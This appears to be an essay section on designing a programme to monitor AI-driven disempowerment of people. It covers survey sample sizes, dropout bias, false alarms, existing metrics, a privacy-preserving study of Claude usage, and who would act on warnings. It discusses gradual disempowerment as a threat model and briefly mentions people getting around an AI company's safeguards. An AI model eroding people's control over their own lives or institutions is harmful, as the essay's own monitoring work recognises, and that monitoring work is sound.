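In Anthropic's March 2026 survey, 69% of participants agreed that they could easily go a whole day without AI, and 31% did not. A monitoring programme might try to detect a rise from 31% to 36% by surveying one random sample of users this year and a separate one next year.

It has to accept some risk of error. At a 5% significance level, if nothing had changed, one comparison in twenty would still appear to show a change. With 80% power, the programme would detect a true rise of this size four times out of five. A common formula, which researchers used in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on pediatric nurse prescribing* to compare nurses' opinions with doctors', gives the number of people for each wave:

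n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power, and come from standard tables such as the one in *Statistical primer*. So:

n = 7.84 × (0.31 × 0.69 + 0.36 × 0.64) ÷ 0.05² = 7.84 × 0.4443 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,393

The programme therefore needs about 1,390 people in each wave. To detect the same rise among 18- to 24-year-olds alone, it would need about that many people of that age. Smaller changes take larger samples to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A rise of 2.5 points would take about 5,500 people per wave. For a large drop, such as staff at the benefits office going from catching 80% of planted errors to catching 60%, about 80 errors in each round would be enough, provided they were spread across many members of staff.

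Interviewing the same people twice can reduce the number. Suppose that, of every 100 people, 14 who could easily go a day without AI this year can't next year, while nine change in the opposite direction. The share still rises by five points. But the 77 people whose answers stay the same no longer add random variation to the comparison, and the calculation becomes:

n = 7.84 × (0.14 + 0.09 − 0.05²) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 713

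About 710 people would have to answer both times, so the programme must recruit more at the start to allow for dropout.

| Design | People in the first wave | People in the second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 1,390 | 1,390 |
| Same people, all return | 710 | 710 |
| Same people, 80% return | 890 | 710 |
| Same people, 28% return, as in Anthropic's survey | 2,500 | 710 |

With dropout as high as Anthropic's, interviewing the same people repeatedly takes more interviews in total than drawing a separate sample each time. But it would show which people had changed, which separate samples can't.

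If the people who leave the survey differ from those who stay, the results can show a change that never happened, and recruiting more people doesn't fix this. Suppose 31% of the first wave couldn't easily go without AI, and nobody's answer changes. If 80% of that group return but only 64% of the others do, perhaps because some have cancelled their subscriptions, the group would make up 36% of the second wave. Comparing the second wave with the whole first wave would then show a false five-point rise. Comparing people with their own earlier answers avoids this mistake but leaves out those who left, so the programme should keep trying to reach people after they stop using AI.

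Tracking more indicators also produces more false alarms. If six independent indicators were each tested at the 5% level and nothing had changed, at least one would appear to change in about 26% of comparisons. The research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos had a similar problem when they surveyed Americans three times in March and April 2026. They estimated that 3.0%, 4.4% and then 4.3% of adults had used Claude in the past week. Claude was the only AI service in the survey with a statistically significant upward trend. But for any single service, chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 4.5% of the time, so a survey that tests several services will occasionally find one even when use hasn't changed.

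Even a real rise to 36% might be good news. A blind man who now has AI read his post to him may find a day without it very hard, but he has more control over his life because he no longer has to wait for a neighbour to read him his bank's letters. Interviews with fifty people behind the rise would show how many were like him and how many had lost the ability to write their own letters. Researchers who study women's empowerment face a similar problem. CGD, a development research organisation, warns that standard household survey questions may fail to capture empowerment.

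### What already exists

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, an earlier version of their conference paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) propose economic, cultural and political metrics. These include workers' share of national income, the proportion of popular content that AI creates, and the complexity of legislation, which may indicate whether people can still understand the law. They also ask how to distinguish AI that extends people's influence from AI that displaces it, which anticipates Krueger's objection. Workers' share of income bears directly on their argument about why institutions look after people. But that share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and laws were already complex long before chatbots existed.

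The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects recent news and metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society. These help track how far AI has spread, but AI's influence can grow without people's influence shrinking. For example, a council clerk who uses AI to answer twice as many complaints may give residents more say.

*Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, by one of Kulveit's co-authors, has also begun collecting warning signs by hand. Albania, for example, appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister after using it as a chatbot to help people with online services. A list like this can pick up events that nobody thought to measure. But the title of minister doesn't show who makes the decisions, and the number of Diella's recommendations that officials had rejected would be more informative.

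In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the Public Record, asking how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. Roughly a quarter expected significant disruption. The share was about a fifth among the 56% who worried about AI leaving people unable to think for themselves, and about a third among the other 44%.

A programme that tracked only worry could mistake less dependent people for more dependent ones. Anthropic concludes that the fear is mostly about the future. Another possibility is that worried people had avoided AI and so had little to lose.

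Anthropic plans to repeat the survey regularly, and the sample is large enough to detect a national change of about one percentage point. The survey is therefore the most promising existing source for the first indicator in the table, although respondents are only guessing how they would cope. Because they came from an online panel, the survey misses people who never go online, who may be the first to suffer when a doctor's surgery stops taking phone calls.

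Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, studied how people use Claude. Each group wrote a set of questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers saw only descriptions of categories and the number of conversations in each, never the conversations themselves.

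The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. But people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and usually adapted what Claude wrote rather than copying it. This is fairly reassuring evidence about whether people approve AI work without reviewing it, but it isn't conclusive. Someone can change a few phrases in a legal letter without understanding it, and the group found that people varied in how much they understood. The pilot also left out business accounts, so it missed many of the offices where checking an AI's work is someone's job.

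Researchers who use this method have to word their questions carefully, because Claude will give an answer even when the conversation doesn't contain one. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of asking about each user's attitude to running. Claude might label someone who wanted book recommendations as disliking running, on the grounds that they prefer to sit still. Similarly, if researchers asked how each person depends on Claude, they would find dependence everywhere unless "not at all" was a possible answer. A change of model could also create a false trend, so researchers should have the old and new models rate the same conversations before comparing one year with the next.

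### Privacy and company control

The most useful way to record growing dependence would be to follow one person from the first questions they ask an AI until they have given an agent dozens of standing permissions, but this would also be the most intrusive. In the pilot, Anthropic drew a fresh random sample for each group and didn't follow anyone over time. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that an earlier Anthropic study had the same limitation, which made emotional dependency difficult to study.

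Anthropic asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to spend two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one category to a popular open-source program. This is good evidence that summaries of many people's conversations can protect privacy. One person would be far easier to identify from a two-year history, even without a name, because few people share the same job, illness and number of children.

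Researchers can get round this by asking for consent. Zhao and colleagues asked participants to share their ChatGPT records, and Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) links people's survey answers to their use of Claude through a system designed to protect privacy. A monitoring programme could pay a panel of volunteers to share such records for several years and let them withdraw at any time. But volunteers may care less about privacy than other people, and their conversations will mention friends and relatives who never agreed to take part. Staff who check AI decisions also need protection. If an office publishes one result for the whole team, managers can't use the planted errors to punish individuals.

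Companies' control over the data is harder to deal with. Anthropic's agreements allowed the three groups to publish findings it might dislike, and it has released the outputs they received. But it chose groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and reviewed the categories before sharing them. Anthropic reports in an appendix that it edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of each group's categories, and only where they described how people had got around its safeguards. It also removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading answers.

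Each of these decisions may well have been sensible, but Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, including when the results become embarrassing. It found the pilot slow and demanding to run, and hasn't decided how far to expand it. One company's records are also incomplete, because someone who switches from Claude to ChatGPT looks the same in them as someone who has given up AI.

Researchers could measure all six indicators without a chatbot company's records. Pollsters can run surveys, anyone can ring a surgery, and a tax office can hold its own drill. Company records matter most for agents, because a household may not know everything its agent does. A law could require companies to give each household a full list of its agent's standing permissions, which volunteers could share with researchers.

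### Who would act on a warning

If callers found that a fifth of surgeries no longer let patients book appointments by speaking to a person, a health ministry could require them to restore the option. An exam board could respond to falling skills by setting a paper that students must sit without AI, and an AI company could make its assistant explain more and write less. None of them could do all three, so if the programme sent every result to one office, that office would be unable to act on most of them.

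The people the public trusts most may also lack the power to act on the results. In the Public Record, 43% of Americans trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 15% for AI companies. But independent experts can't, for example, order a bank to answer its telephone. One solution would be for a university or national statistics office to collect and publish the results, and for a regulator to be required to reply publicly within, say, three months.

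They should agree in advance on what would trigger a response, much as the Amish set a date for reviewing their rules. Otherwise a ministry that had spent heavily on AI could explain away each bad result. But organisations learn to meet fixed thresholds. A surgery that knew when the callers would ring could put extra staff on the telephones that morning, so the calls should be unannounced.

Some warnings will be false, so the first response should be easy to correct, as Collingridge advised. A health ministry could ask surgeries to keep their telephone lines open for another year while the callers try again and researchers interview patients who failed to get through.
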